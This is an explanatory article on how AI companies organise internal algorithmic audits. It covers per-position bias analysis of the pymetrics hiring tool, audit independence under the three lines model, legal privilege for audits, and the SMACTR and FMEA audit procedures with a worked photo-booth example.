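# Internal algorithmic audits at AI companies: how they are organised, what their metrics miss, and the errors users do not report

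## What an internal algorithmic audit is

An internal algorithmic audit is a structured check by a company's employees of whether an AI system, or the controls around it, meets stated standards. Companies audit systems that make decisions about people, such as tools that screen job applicants, score borrowers or moderate posts, as well as systems that generate text and images. Auditors look for unfair outcomes, meaning systematically worse results for one group than another without a justification that the standard accepts. They also look for harmful outputs, meaning individual answers, images or decisions that injure, mislead or wrong someone. The practice borrows from financial auditing and from safety engineering in aviation and medicine.

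### A hiring tool that passed in aggregate

pymetrics sold screening software to large employers. Applicants played online games, and for each client the company trained a model to tell the play of at least 50 people already in the role from that of random players. The model then recommended an applicant or did not, and employers usually rejected those it did not recommend. pymetrics was the provider of this system (the company that develops it and supplies it to others), and the employers were its deployers.

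US regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule: they may investigate when one group's selection rate falls below 80% of the most-selected group's rate and chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The company pymetrics tried to remove bias from each of its hiring models, and its researchers reported no gap of that size. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions and at first found the same. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

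But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues did this for the 772 positions with enough data and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of them. Those positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions as often as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

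An auditor of such a tool has to decide who does the checking, what they measure, and how much to infer when the people affected don't complain. The pymetrics records provide information on the first two. They contain no complaints and no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they cannot show that the models rejected people who would have done the job well.

Some evidence on complaints comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 forbids employers to use automated hiring tools without a bias audit and notices to candidates. Enforcement began in July 2023, according to the *DCWP AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The state comptroller later reviewed two years of that enforcement. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the comptroller found extremely few complaints and that the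 department had never examined why. Failures in handling calls may be part of the reason. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools never reached the department, and Timko and Schmidt mention a test caller who was told to take the complaint to the employer. A more basic obstacle is that rejected applicants see only their own rejection and can't see how often the tool rejects everyone else.

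### How an audit differs from other checks

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) uses a definition from a software standard of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, in which an audit is an independent evaluation of conformance to regulations, standards, plans and procedures. An auditor therefore reports whether a system meets specific criteria, which may come from a law, an industry norm or the company's own published principles. The paper proposes using company principles because firmer criteria were lacking, but acknowledges the criticism that such principles are vague.

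If an audit's standard is narrow, the audit can miss problems outside it. *Null Compliance* (2024) avoids the term "bias audits" for New York's mandatory checks because they measure only disparate impact, a gap in outcomes between groups, and only by race and gender. A tool that marked down older applicants could pass. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance appears to let auditors merge data from many employers, the same step that hid the gaps at pymetrics.

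Quality assurance also checks a product against requirements, but those requirements concern whether the product works. Raji and colleagues give the analogy of a power plant that produces electricity reliably but pollutes the river. Similarly, an AI system can pass every engineering test and still breach the company's fairness commitments.

Model evaluation is a broader term than audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system, and "verification" for confirming that a claim is true. An audit may draw on both. For example, an accuracy of 91% is an evaluation result. It supports an audit finding only once a standard has set what accuracy is good enough, and for which users.

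Red teamers attack a system to discover how it can fail. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), they mainly aim to cover the system's whole "harm surface". Because they choose attacks they expect to work, their results show that a failure is possible but give little evidence of how often ordinary users run into it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) therefore treats red teaming as one part of a wider testing programme.

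An impact assessment is an attempt to foresee how a system might change people's health, rights, livelihoods or communities, and how severe the damage could be. In the procedure that Raji and colleagues propose, the auditors write one at the start to help them decide what to test.

### First, second and third parties

Audits are usually classified by the auditor's relationship to the company. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, describes first-party audits as the work of internal teams, second-party audits as the work of contractors, and third-party audits as the work of people with no contractual relationship to the company. Internal audits are therefore first-party, while external audits can be second-party or third-party.

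Companies do not always keep internal and external audits distinct. pymetrics hired the academics Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data, and the company marketed the result as a "third-party audit". Many researchers objected in an open letter because pymetrics had paid for the study and several pymetrics employees were co-authors. Bommasani and colleagues, by contrast, had a data agreement that gave the company supplying the data no power to edit or veto their research.

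A lack of independence may not be why staff and contractors missed the problem. The staff's aggregate figures were correct, and Bommasani and colleagues reproduced the finding. Analysing each position separately changed the answer. An employee with the same records could have done this, though it is harder to say whether an employee would have been as keen to do it.

Inside access matters because much of a system is invisible from outside. An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least this much access, because it provides evidence about the actual system and lets the auditor test new cases. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that access to the model's internal workings lets an auditor mount stronger attacks and interpret the model's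 behaviour more fully. It adds that access to the training data, code, documentation and internal test results lets the auditor scrutinise how the company built the system and aim tests at likely weak points.

Employees can in principle have access to all of this and to intermediate versions of the model that no customer ever sees, and they can question the engineers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists staff interviews, incident records, logs, monitoring systems and codebases among the sources an internal auditor might use. The paper uses "internal audit" in the corporate governance sense, to mean a function that reports directly to the board. A responsible AI team, whose staff help product teams find and reduce harms, may do similar work without the protection of reporting to the board.

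Internal auditors have inside access, but they are less independent than outside auditors, or at least appear to be. Brundage and colleagues warn that internal safety teams may face pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, observe that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies seldom share the results. In one exception, the press reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that there are many more possible evaluators outside a provider than inside it, and that internal teams have gaps in their perspectives and expertise.

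Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, made the case for internal audits in 2020 in response to a run of external ones. Journalists and academics had exposed serious failures, but usually after a system had been released and had harmed people, and they usually had only its outputs to work from. An internal team could examine a product during development and recommend that the company drop it. Raji and colleagues set out a five-stage procedure, SMACTR, and described the work as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which they considered a virtue in an industry that moves fast.

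### Selection rates and error rates

For a system that makes yes-or-no decisions, the auditor's basic measures are three fractions, calculated separately for each group. The counts below are invented for a tool that screens 1,000 applicants, on the assumption that the auditor knows who was qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, recommended | 360 | 70 |
| Qualified, rejected | 40 | 30 |
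| Unqualified, recommended | 40 | 15 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 360 | 85 |
| **Selection rate** | 400/800 = 50% | 85/200 = 42.5% |
| **False negative rate** | 40/400 = 10% | 30/100 = 30% |
| **False positive rate** | 40/400 = 10% | 15/100 = 15% |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool recommends. The false negative rate is the share of *qualified* applicants whom it wrongly rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of *unqualified* applicants whom it wrongly recommends. The two error rates have different denominators, which are easy to confuse.

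This tool is right 87.5% of the time. Its impact ratio, group B's selection rate divided by group A's, is 42.5/50 = 0.85, which clears the four-fifths threshold. The rule's second condition concerns chance, and the usual test is

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate for both groups together. A z of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant. Here p is 0.485 and z comes to about 1.9, just short. By the four-fifths rule there is no adverse impact. Yet a qualified member of group B is three times as likely as a qualified member of group A to face rejection, and the same formula applied to the false negative rates gives a z of about 5.2. An auditor whose standard mentions only selection rates would pass this tool.

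Selection rates are easier to calculate than error rates because a company can get them from its logs. Error rates require independent knowledge of who was qualified, and employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed.

Which error matters more depends on what a "yes" means. In hiring, a false negative harms the applicant. In criminal justice, the harm may come from false positives instead. The news organisation ProPublica found that a score for predicting reoffending falsely flagged Black defendants more often than White ones. Both errors can be serious, as in a hypothetical tool that Raji and colleagues discuss for screening reports of child abuse, where a false positive may break up a family and a false negative may leave a child in danger. They argue that choosing between the two is a question of values, and that auditors should get the company to state its choice.

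### The counterfactual test

Another method tests whether the system would have treated the same person differently had they belonged to another group. It comes from field studies of discrimination. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes how researchers sent pairs of testers, closely matched except for one trait such as ethnicity, to deal with the same landlord, and recorded many such encounters to look for a pattern. In 2014, Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed adapting the idea to algorithms. The auditor takes a résumé, a loan application or a prompt, changes only the name or another group marker, submits both versions and compares the results.

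Suppose an auditor runs 500 pairs of résumés that differ only in the name through a screening tool. In 460 pairs, both versions get the same decision. In 30, only the version with the first group's name succeeds, and in 10, only the other version does. The 40 pairs with different decisions are the ones that show which group the tool favours. If the name made no difference, they should split about evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 30 to 10 would arise by chance roughly twice in a thousand trials. Names can also suggest age or social class, so a careful auditor uses many names for each group. A text generator's answers vary from one run to the next, so the auditor has to run each version several times and compare the two sets of answers.

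The counterfactual test needs only black-box access and does not require knowing who is qualified. It misses any disadvantage that does not pass through the marker being swapped, such as a name. The pymetrics models used game play and did not see names, so swapping names would have found nothing, even though the models had an adverse impact. Other inputs can act as proxies for race even when race is not in the data. An auditor who finds no counterfactual gap therefore still has to compare results by group.

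### Kinds of unfair outcome

These measures best suit harms from unfair allocation, where a system helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place in a ranking, and the person loses something definite. This includes cases where an employer uses a general-purpose chatbot to sort applications.

In other cases the product works worse for some people, though nobody is refused anything. An external audit of facial analysis systems, cited by Raji and colleagues, found large differences in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Raji and colleagues also imagine a photo booth that takes the picture when it detects a smile. It would fail more often for some autistic people, and for people whose culture expects a straight face in a formal photograph. Error rates by group still show this kind of harm if the test data include enough people from each group.

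Demeaning or stereotyped content is harder to count. A reviewer can recognise a slur in a single chatbot answer, but a stereotype may appear only across many outputs. If an image generator draws a man every time someone asks for a surgeon, no single picture is wrong. Because there is no correct answer from which to compute a false positive rate, the company has to write down beforehand what it regards as demeaning and how skewed a set of pictures may be. People then have to judge large samples of output against those criteria.

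## Setting up the audit team: independence, authority and access

The person who writes those criteria, runs the tests and tells the company when a product fails usually has a manager, who may want the product released on time. The standard arrangement in corporate governance is to keep at least one group of checkers outside the chain of command they check.

### The three lines model

The Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, divides responsibility for managing risk among three groups. The first line is everyone who builds and delivers the product. Product teams are responsible for the risks their work creates, so if a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants from one group, they have to fix it. The second line is specialists in areas such as compliance, security and quality, who help set the rules, give advice and challenge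 the product teams. The third line is internal audit, which examines how well the other two manage risk and reports its findings to the board of directors.

Under the model, internal audit is separate from management, which includes both product teams and specialist reviewers. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan and its budget, and can meet the executive without managers present. Auditors have free access to the people, records and data they need. They do not give assurance on work that they run or recently ran. For example, a chief audit executive who also takes charge of compliance can no longer give the board independent assurance about it.

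Most responsible AI teams belong to the second line. They write fairness policies, advise engineers, build testing tools and review products before launch, all of which informs managers' decisions. The IIA says second-line roles are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines", so even a direct line to the board doesn't make these teams fully independent. A team that helped choose the fairness measure for a hiring tool has a stake in that measure, so it is badly placed to report a year later that it was the wrong one.

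Second-line work is still useful, because a reviewer who sits with the engineers can often get a flaw fixed before anyone writes a report about it. Either line could also carry out the five-stage procedure that Raji and colleagues proposed, but the lines differ in who receives the results and who can suppress them.

### The case for a third line at AI companies

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies internal audit to companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems. Outside directors on the board work part-time and rely on executives for information, and the executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and a head of audit tells it how far to trust the risk officer's report. If the risk officer reports that a chatbot passed its bias tests, the head of audit might add that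 the tests covered only English.

Schuett gives several reasons to doubt a developer's own test results. The developer chooses which evaluations to run and may leave some out. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who build a model are often the ones who evaluate it, and because they have strong incentives to release it, they may unintentionally play down a worrying result. An auditor could sit in on the discussion of results and challenge convenient interpretations. Internal audit could also take reports from whistleblowers. For example, an engineer whose research lead threatens to fire them for raising a concern could take that concern to the auditors, who would report it to the board.

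The paper deals mainly with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. It notes that the same function could also check whether a company follows its ethics principles, including whether it pays enough attention to historically marginalised communities.

An internal audit function has drawbacks. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal auditor would plausibly have found flaws in that work and delayed the release by further weeks or months. Senior managers also tend to find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Few people know both AI and auditing. Public evidence available in 2024 suggested that no frontier developer had an internal audit function.

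European rules have since pushed in this direction. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) offers developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Under Commitment 8, companies that sign assign four responsibilities:

- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
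- The executives who run research and products own the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, and must not also run research or products.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit, backed by an internal audit function or its equivalent, assures the board that the whole process is adequate. External assurance supplements this where appropriate.

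These are the three lines with a board committee above them. Signatories also commit to giving the people in these roles suitable staff, money, information and computing power. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* presumes that a company with this structure meets the commitment, but allows other ways of meeting it, and smaller companies can use a simpler version. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter as a whole goes far beyond current industry practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission is scheduled to start enforcing them a year later.

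The commitment has limited reach over unfair outcomes. A vendor of hiring software like pymetrics would have no obligations under it, because such a vendor does not supply a general-purpose model of that size. Commitment 9, on serious incidents, covers discrimination more directly. If a signatory's model leads to a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, the company must report the breach within 15 days of learning that the model was involved.

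### Four design choices

Gomez and colleagues wrote their guide to help companies carry out Commitment 8. They focus on catastrophic risks, but a company looking for unfair outcomes must also decide what to audit, who should audit it, how often, and with what access.

Auditors can examine the model, the system of controls around it, or the governance process for deciding what happens to it. The table shows the paper's ratings applied to a hiring tool.

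| Level | Example of an audit question | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the current version reject qualified applicants from one group more often? | Fastest | High: needs scarce specialists and can hold up a release |
| System | Do the logs capture every decision, and does anyone act on an alert? | More slowly | Medium: ordinary IT audit skills carry over |
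| Governance | Who can release a tool that failed its bias test, and what do they see first? | Slowest | Low: mostly interviews and documents |

Model-level findings come closest to the harm, but they go out of date. Gomez and colleagues attribute this to new attacks and new model designs. In fairness work, the causes are likely to be more mundane, such as retraining, a new client or a change in who applies. A clean result for one of pymetrics' client models, for example, was weak evidence about the next. Frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, according to a figure the paper cites, so about three releases would pass between annual model audits.

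Governance findings last longest because companies seldom change who has authority over what, but they can fail to reflect how the technology actually behaves. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, yet it left known weaknesses in its software unpatched. A fairness review could fail in the same way if every sign-off form were completed correctly but recorded only an aggregate score, which can hide poor results for particular groups. Governance audits therefore need to include some testing of models, even if only on a sample of products.

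An in-house team knows the company's systems, can follow a problem until someone fixes it, and keeps sensitive data inside the company, but outsiders may find it less credible. Recruiting auditors from the safety team solves the skills shortage but weakens their independence if they audit controls they recently designed. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period.

An outside firm can start quickly and brings established audit methods, but it knows less about the product, needs data to leave the company, and may hope to sell consulting services to the same client. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. For AI developers, the paper favours co-sourcing, in which an internal audit chief keeps control of the plan and brings in specialists for particular audits. This looks like the best of the three options for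 fairness work too, provided the specialists control their own conclusions. The dispute over pymetrics' "third-party audit" showed that an outside auditor's name adds little credibility without that control.

A company has to decide both how often to revise its audit plan and how often to audit each area. Professional standards call for a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends reviewing it every quarter. Auditors typically visit high-risk areas annually, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. This schedule is slow for AI, but quarterly audits would take a lot of time from the engineers and safety staff who have to attend interviews and find documents. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the riskiest areas or the aftermath of an incident.

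Two options are faster. An ad hoc review takes six to eight weeks and gives a narrower answer about one urgent problem. Continuous auditing uses software to check records as they come in. It works well for selection rates by group where a company records group membership, but poorly for error rates, which can't be calculated from the logs alone. The monitoring software also needs auditing, a difficulty that the paper describes as a potential "infinite regress".

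The last choice is access, and the paper distinguishes four kinds of information:

- *Structural* information, such as organisation charts and policies, shows who is supposed to decide.
- *Procedural* information, such as system documentation and test methods, shows how a control is supposed to work.
- *Operational* information, such as interviews and incident records, shows whether people follow the procedure.
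- *Technical* information, such as logs, test results, code and the model itself, shows what the system does.

Without operational evidence, an auditor can confirm only that a control exists and makes sense on paper. In audits related to Boeing's 737 MAX, the documented procedures existed, but only operational evidence showed that people systematically failed to follow them. Similarly, a company might require recruiters to review every rejection by its hiring tool, while logs show that they spend two seconds on each.

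Technical access carries the greatest security risk, because a leaked model could do serious damage. Companies can reduce the risk with secure rooms, time limits and monitored sessions. OpenAI, for example, gave the outside evaluator Apollo Research temporary, rate-limited access to its models' reasoning traces. If auditors still cannot get the evidence they need, Gomez and colleagues recommend offering only "limited assurance" and explaining how the missing evidence affects the conclusions.

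### How the work gets done

Few responsible AI teams started from a design like this. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people doing such work at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Fourteen worked on it alone, and 11 volunteered their time on top of their jobs. Their employers mostly acted after bad press or under legal pressure, and some staff learned to use this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica found out. In several cases a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go live. Some volunteers had trouble getting credit for the work in their performance reviews. By the time the researchers submitted their paper in October 2020, some interviewees had left their organisations.

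Responsible AI work in companies has since become more formal. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. In the earlier studies, developers came across biases by chance or started informal checks after a casual conversation at work, and some were told to focus on avoiding public scandals. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialist job titles, dedicated procedures for fairness testing and oversight boards with members from different departments. Good documentation now counts towards some employees' performance targets.

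More than 120 of the 161 papers report that people doing this work, including those with formal responsibility for it, often lack the expertise it needs. In one study, participants worried about sex discrimination deleted the sex column from the data, which leaves its proxies in place. In another, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them and used the ones they picked to argue that the model was fair. This should worry an auditor, because anyone who may choose the metric after seeing the results can decide whether the model passes. The invented screening tool in the previous section, for example, passes on selection rates but fails badly on false negatives.

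Audit teams are also short of time and staff. Across more than 120 papers, Deng and colleagues find that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other development work. Reviewers often have to fit into the product team's schedule, which leaves time only for surface-level checks, and leadership resists reviews that would cost money or delay a launch. These problems are worst at start-ups. Legal and practical limits on collecting demographic data are another obstacle, because an auditor with access to every log in the company may still not know which applicants belong to which group.

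Most of this evidence is what practitioners told researchers. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the papers, and only two papers used controlled experiments. People willing to talk about responsible AI probably work at companies that do at least some of it. The shift towards formal roles appears in enough separate studies to be believable, but these studies can't establish what share of companies have made it.

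### Who can stop a launch

A formal role may not come with any power. Rakova and colleagues took their early findings to a workshop at a machine learning conference, where one recommendation was to create veto power at several levels of an organisation. Without a veto or similar power, a reviewer who finds a problem can only try to persuade the people who want to launch.

Facebook's civil rights audit shows that auditors can be independent enough to criticise a company but have no power to make it act. Under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, the company commissioned outside auditors in 2018. Their 89-page report, delivered in July 2020, called Facebook's approach "too reactive and piecemeal". According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, the chief operating officer promised to put more of the proposals into practice but did not promise to make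 every change.

AI companies' published rules for stopping a launch mostly concern catastrophic risk. Schuett notes that OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, allowed the board to overrule senior management, and that Anthropic's equivalent policy required board approval for changes to the policy itself. Under OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to deploy after hearing from an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse that decision. These rules cover dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They would not apply to a chatbot that ranked job applicants unfairly, and they do not identify anyone who could hold back a product for that reason.

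A team without authority of its own also depends on management for its existence. Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team was one of the best-known responsible AI teams in the industry. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of the Rakova study, led the team, which had published evidence of bias in Twitter's own algorithms. In November 2022, about a week after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off roughly half its staff and dissolved the team.

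Reporting to the board would not have protected the team, because Musk had removed the directors when he took over and made himself the only one. A reporting line to the board protects auditors from management only when the board and management are different people. At a company with one dominant owner, a contract with outsiders or a legal duty to keep auditing would protect auditors more than any reporting structure.

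### The legal reason not to look

Even a company that wants to know about its failures may hesitate to write them down. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A memo recording that a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants from one group three times as often as those from other groups would greatly help a plaintiff. A company that never ran the test can still lose the case, but the plaintiff will find it harder to prove that the company knew about the problem.

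Companies often route sensitive audits through their lawyers. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) the Supreme Court applied it to what employees tell company lawyers in an internal investigation. A related rule protects documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so a plaintiff who can't read the lawyer's memo can still request the company's hiring records and analyse them. Routine audits are harder to protect under either rule because their main purpose is to improve the product.

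Some courts have recognised a "self-critical analysis privilege" for candid internal reviews. It dates from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal court let a hospital withhold the minutes of staff meetings about the quality of its care. In *Banks v. Lockheed-Georgia* (1971), another court let an employer withhold its own team's frank assessment of its equal-opportunity record, though not the facts and statistics behind it. But in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to shield a university's confidential peer reviews from an investigation into a tenure decision, and in *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court declined to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews. Because courts disagree, a company deciding whether to commission an audit can't count on the privilege.

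The argument for protecting audits from disclosure in court is that people write frankly only when they don't expect their words to be used there. Without protection, auditors may write vaguely, or companies may not audit at all, and problems they could have caught early will go on hurting people. The *Dowling* court doubted this for safety reviews, because companies already have good reasons to carry them out, including avoiding accidents and the lawsuits that follow. That reasoning is weaker for bias because, unlike an unsafe ship, which will eventually have an accident that people notice, a biased ranking may never produce an event that anyone could sue over.

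Secrecy can defeat the purpose of an audit. It deprives people harmed by a system of what may be the best evidence of that harm. Sharing a privileged report widely within the company can put the privilege at risk, so lawyers restrict who sees it and may exclude the engineers who could fix the problem. Outsiders also can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The German Marshall Fund uses the term "audit-washing" for a company claiming credit for a check that gives false assurance. It cites a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission, which suggested perfect compliance for a period in which courts had ruled against several of the company's services.

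As a compromise, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1996 to let lenders keep the results of their own discrimination tests confidential, but only if they act to correct any likely violation they find. That condition addresses much of the case against secrecy. However, the protection covers only tests that generate new information, such as sending matched pairs of testers to ask for loans, and excludes analysis of existing loan files. A lender's counterfactual test could therefore qualify, though it could not protect a comparison of its actual approval rates by group, which is the kind of analysis that exposed the gaps at pymetrics.

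### Outsiders with an employee's access

A company can try to combine independence with access by giving outside reviewers the access of an employee. Anthropic has partly done this with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on catastrophic risk from AI that automates research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the materials it drew on, including a version with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tried to mark which of its conclusions rest on evidence that readers can't see. This is a good deal more than black-box access, but the reviewers still worked largely from documents and answers that the company supplied.

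A company could go further and let outside assessors work inside it for months, with much the same access to staff, systems and records as employees. Regulators already station examiners inside large banks. The company would still want some say over publication, because assessors with that much access will come across trade secrets and details that could help an attacker. It might give up any veto over their conclusions but keep the right to redact confidential passages or ask for a delay.

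Such terms would deal with much of the independence problem. An embedded assessor works for someone other than the company and can notice things nobody thought to document. The limits on publication matter most when the finding is bad. A redaction may protect a real secret or remove the example that would have convinced readers, and the public can't tell which. A delay can mean that a report comes out after the launch it was about. The assessors would also lack the authority of bank examiners, whom banks must accept by law. An AI company that had invited assessors in could decline to renew the agreement.

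## Carrying out an audit of one system

Auditors with enough independence and access still need a procedure. Raji and colleagues proposed one called SMACTR, named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact is any document or record that the project produces.

| Stage | What happens | Main documents | Decision it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm | Product team: requirements, statement of principles. Auditors: ethical review, social impact assessment | What to investigate, and whether the use is acceptable at all |
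| Mapping | Auditors find out who built what, interview them and list possible failures | Map of the people involved, interview notes, first failure analysis | Which failures to test first |
| Artifact collection | Auditors gather records about the model and its data | Product team: model cards, datasheets. Auditors: checklist of what exists | Whether there is enough evidence to start testing |
| Testing | Auditors try to make the system fail | Test results, chart of ethical risks | Which principles the product puts at risk, and how badly |
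| Reflection | Auditors and engineers compare the results with the principles | Jointly: mitigation plan. Auditors: summary report | Launch, fix first or abandon |

### What auditors do at each stage

Auditors have little contact with the system during scoping. They read the product team's plans and examine what happened when this company or others deployed similar systems. Their ethical review should include independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. Raji and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers for a first opinion, then asking whether they might come to regret that opinion.

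Mapping consists largely of interviews. On a big project, each decision can make sense to the person who made it and still cause trouble when combined with others. For example, an engineer might choose a dataset because it is convenient, without knowing that another team plans to sell the product abroad. Auditors also ask what the team's metrics leave out.

During artifact collection, auditors look particularly for datasheets and model cards. A datasheet describes a dataset, including how it was collected and whether anyone reviewed the ethics of collecting it. A model card describes a trained model, including its intended uses, its known limits and its performance for different groups. The team under audit normally writes both documents, so they are more useful for deciding what to test than for proving that the product works.

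In the testing stage, auditors feed the system inputs they expect to make it fail. They rank each risk as high, medium or low by combining how often the failure occurred in tests with the severity they assigned earlier. At the reflection stage, they agree a mitigation plan with the engineers and write a summary report for whoever can stop the launch. All the documents go into a design history file, an idea borrowed from the medical device industry, where manufacturers must record how they designed and checked each product.

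### Failure modes and effects analysis

Auditors decide what to test with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers in aerospace and medicine use to anticipate failures. The team breaks the product into functions. For each function it lists the ways it could fail, the effect on people, the cause and any existing safeguard. It then scores every failure and tests the worst ones first. A common score is the risk priority number:

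risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection.

Occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection usually gets a higher score when existing checks are less likely to catch the failure in time.

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapted SMACTR for medicine and illustrated it with an audit of software that finds hip fractures on X-rays. The audit scored each failure's severity from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death) and its occurrence from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). It did not score detection because hospital staff could not easily catch most of the errors, so nearly every failure would have had the same detection score.

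Liu and colleagues stress that the number only ranks risks and does not measure safety. The scores are labels for rough categories, and multiplying them can give the same result for a rare disaster and a daily nuisance. Auditors can also easily score a failure by its effect on the average user. *FMEA-AI* (Li and Chignell, 2022) addresses this with a version of FMEA for fairness, in which auditors name the affected groups when they rate likelihood and severity.

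The scores can be little more than guesses. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes interviews with 30 people who assess the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies. Most liked FMEA's structure, but one said that a harm might be 10% or 90% likely and nobody could tell which. These were first impressions after an introduction of about five minutes. Language models can help draft the list of failures, but *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that the scores the models give are inconsistent and need human checking.

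### A worked example: the photo booth

Raji and colleagues imagine a consultancy whose principles are transparency, fairness, safety, responsibility and privacy. Its first client wants smile-triggered photo booths. At the scoping stage the project looks almost harmless, since the worst outcome seems to be a customer annoyed at not getting a photo.

In the mapping stage, auditors identify the customers whom a smile trigger would exclude. Research on similar systems suggests further problems. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) reports that about 41% of the images sampled from two datasets showed posed expressions, and that many of the faces that models labelled with a negative emotion were smiling.

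Auditors can use a real model card as an example when collecting artifacts. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) includes one for a smile detector trained on CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity photographs. When the detector reported that an older man was smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed smiles more often in men than in women. In a photo booth triggered by smiles, a falsely detected smile would take the photo too soon, and a missed smile would leave the customer waiting. The card includes a warning against using the detector to judge emotion, and it gives no results by race or skin type.

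Raji and colleagues report who appears in the CelebA dataset, but they swap two of the figures. They describe the dataset as 85.8% darker-skinned and 14.2% lighter-skinned. Their source, *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), gives 85.8% lighter-skinned and 14.2% darker-skinned. An engineer who relied on the misprint would collect more photographs of the group that already dominates the data. The other figures match the source: 42% of the images show men, and 22.1% show people aged 46 or over. If these traits were independent, darker-skinned men aged 46 or over would appear in only about 1.3% of the images, so the auditors would need to gather extra test photographs of them.

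The FMEA might then look like this. The rows and scores are invented. The scales follow the hip-fracture audit, except that a severity of 3 here means someone goes without the service or is judged unfairly.

| Failure | Likely cause | Severity | Occurrence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer doesn't smile, so the booth never takes the photo | A smile is the only trigger | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Customer smiles, but the booth misses it | Too few older or darker-skinned faces in the training data | 3 | 3 | 9 |
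| Booth stores face images without consent | Storage is on by default | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Booth takes the photo before the customer smiles | False positives, especially for older men | 1 | 3 | 3 |
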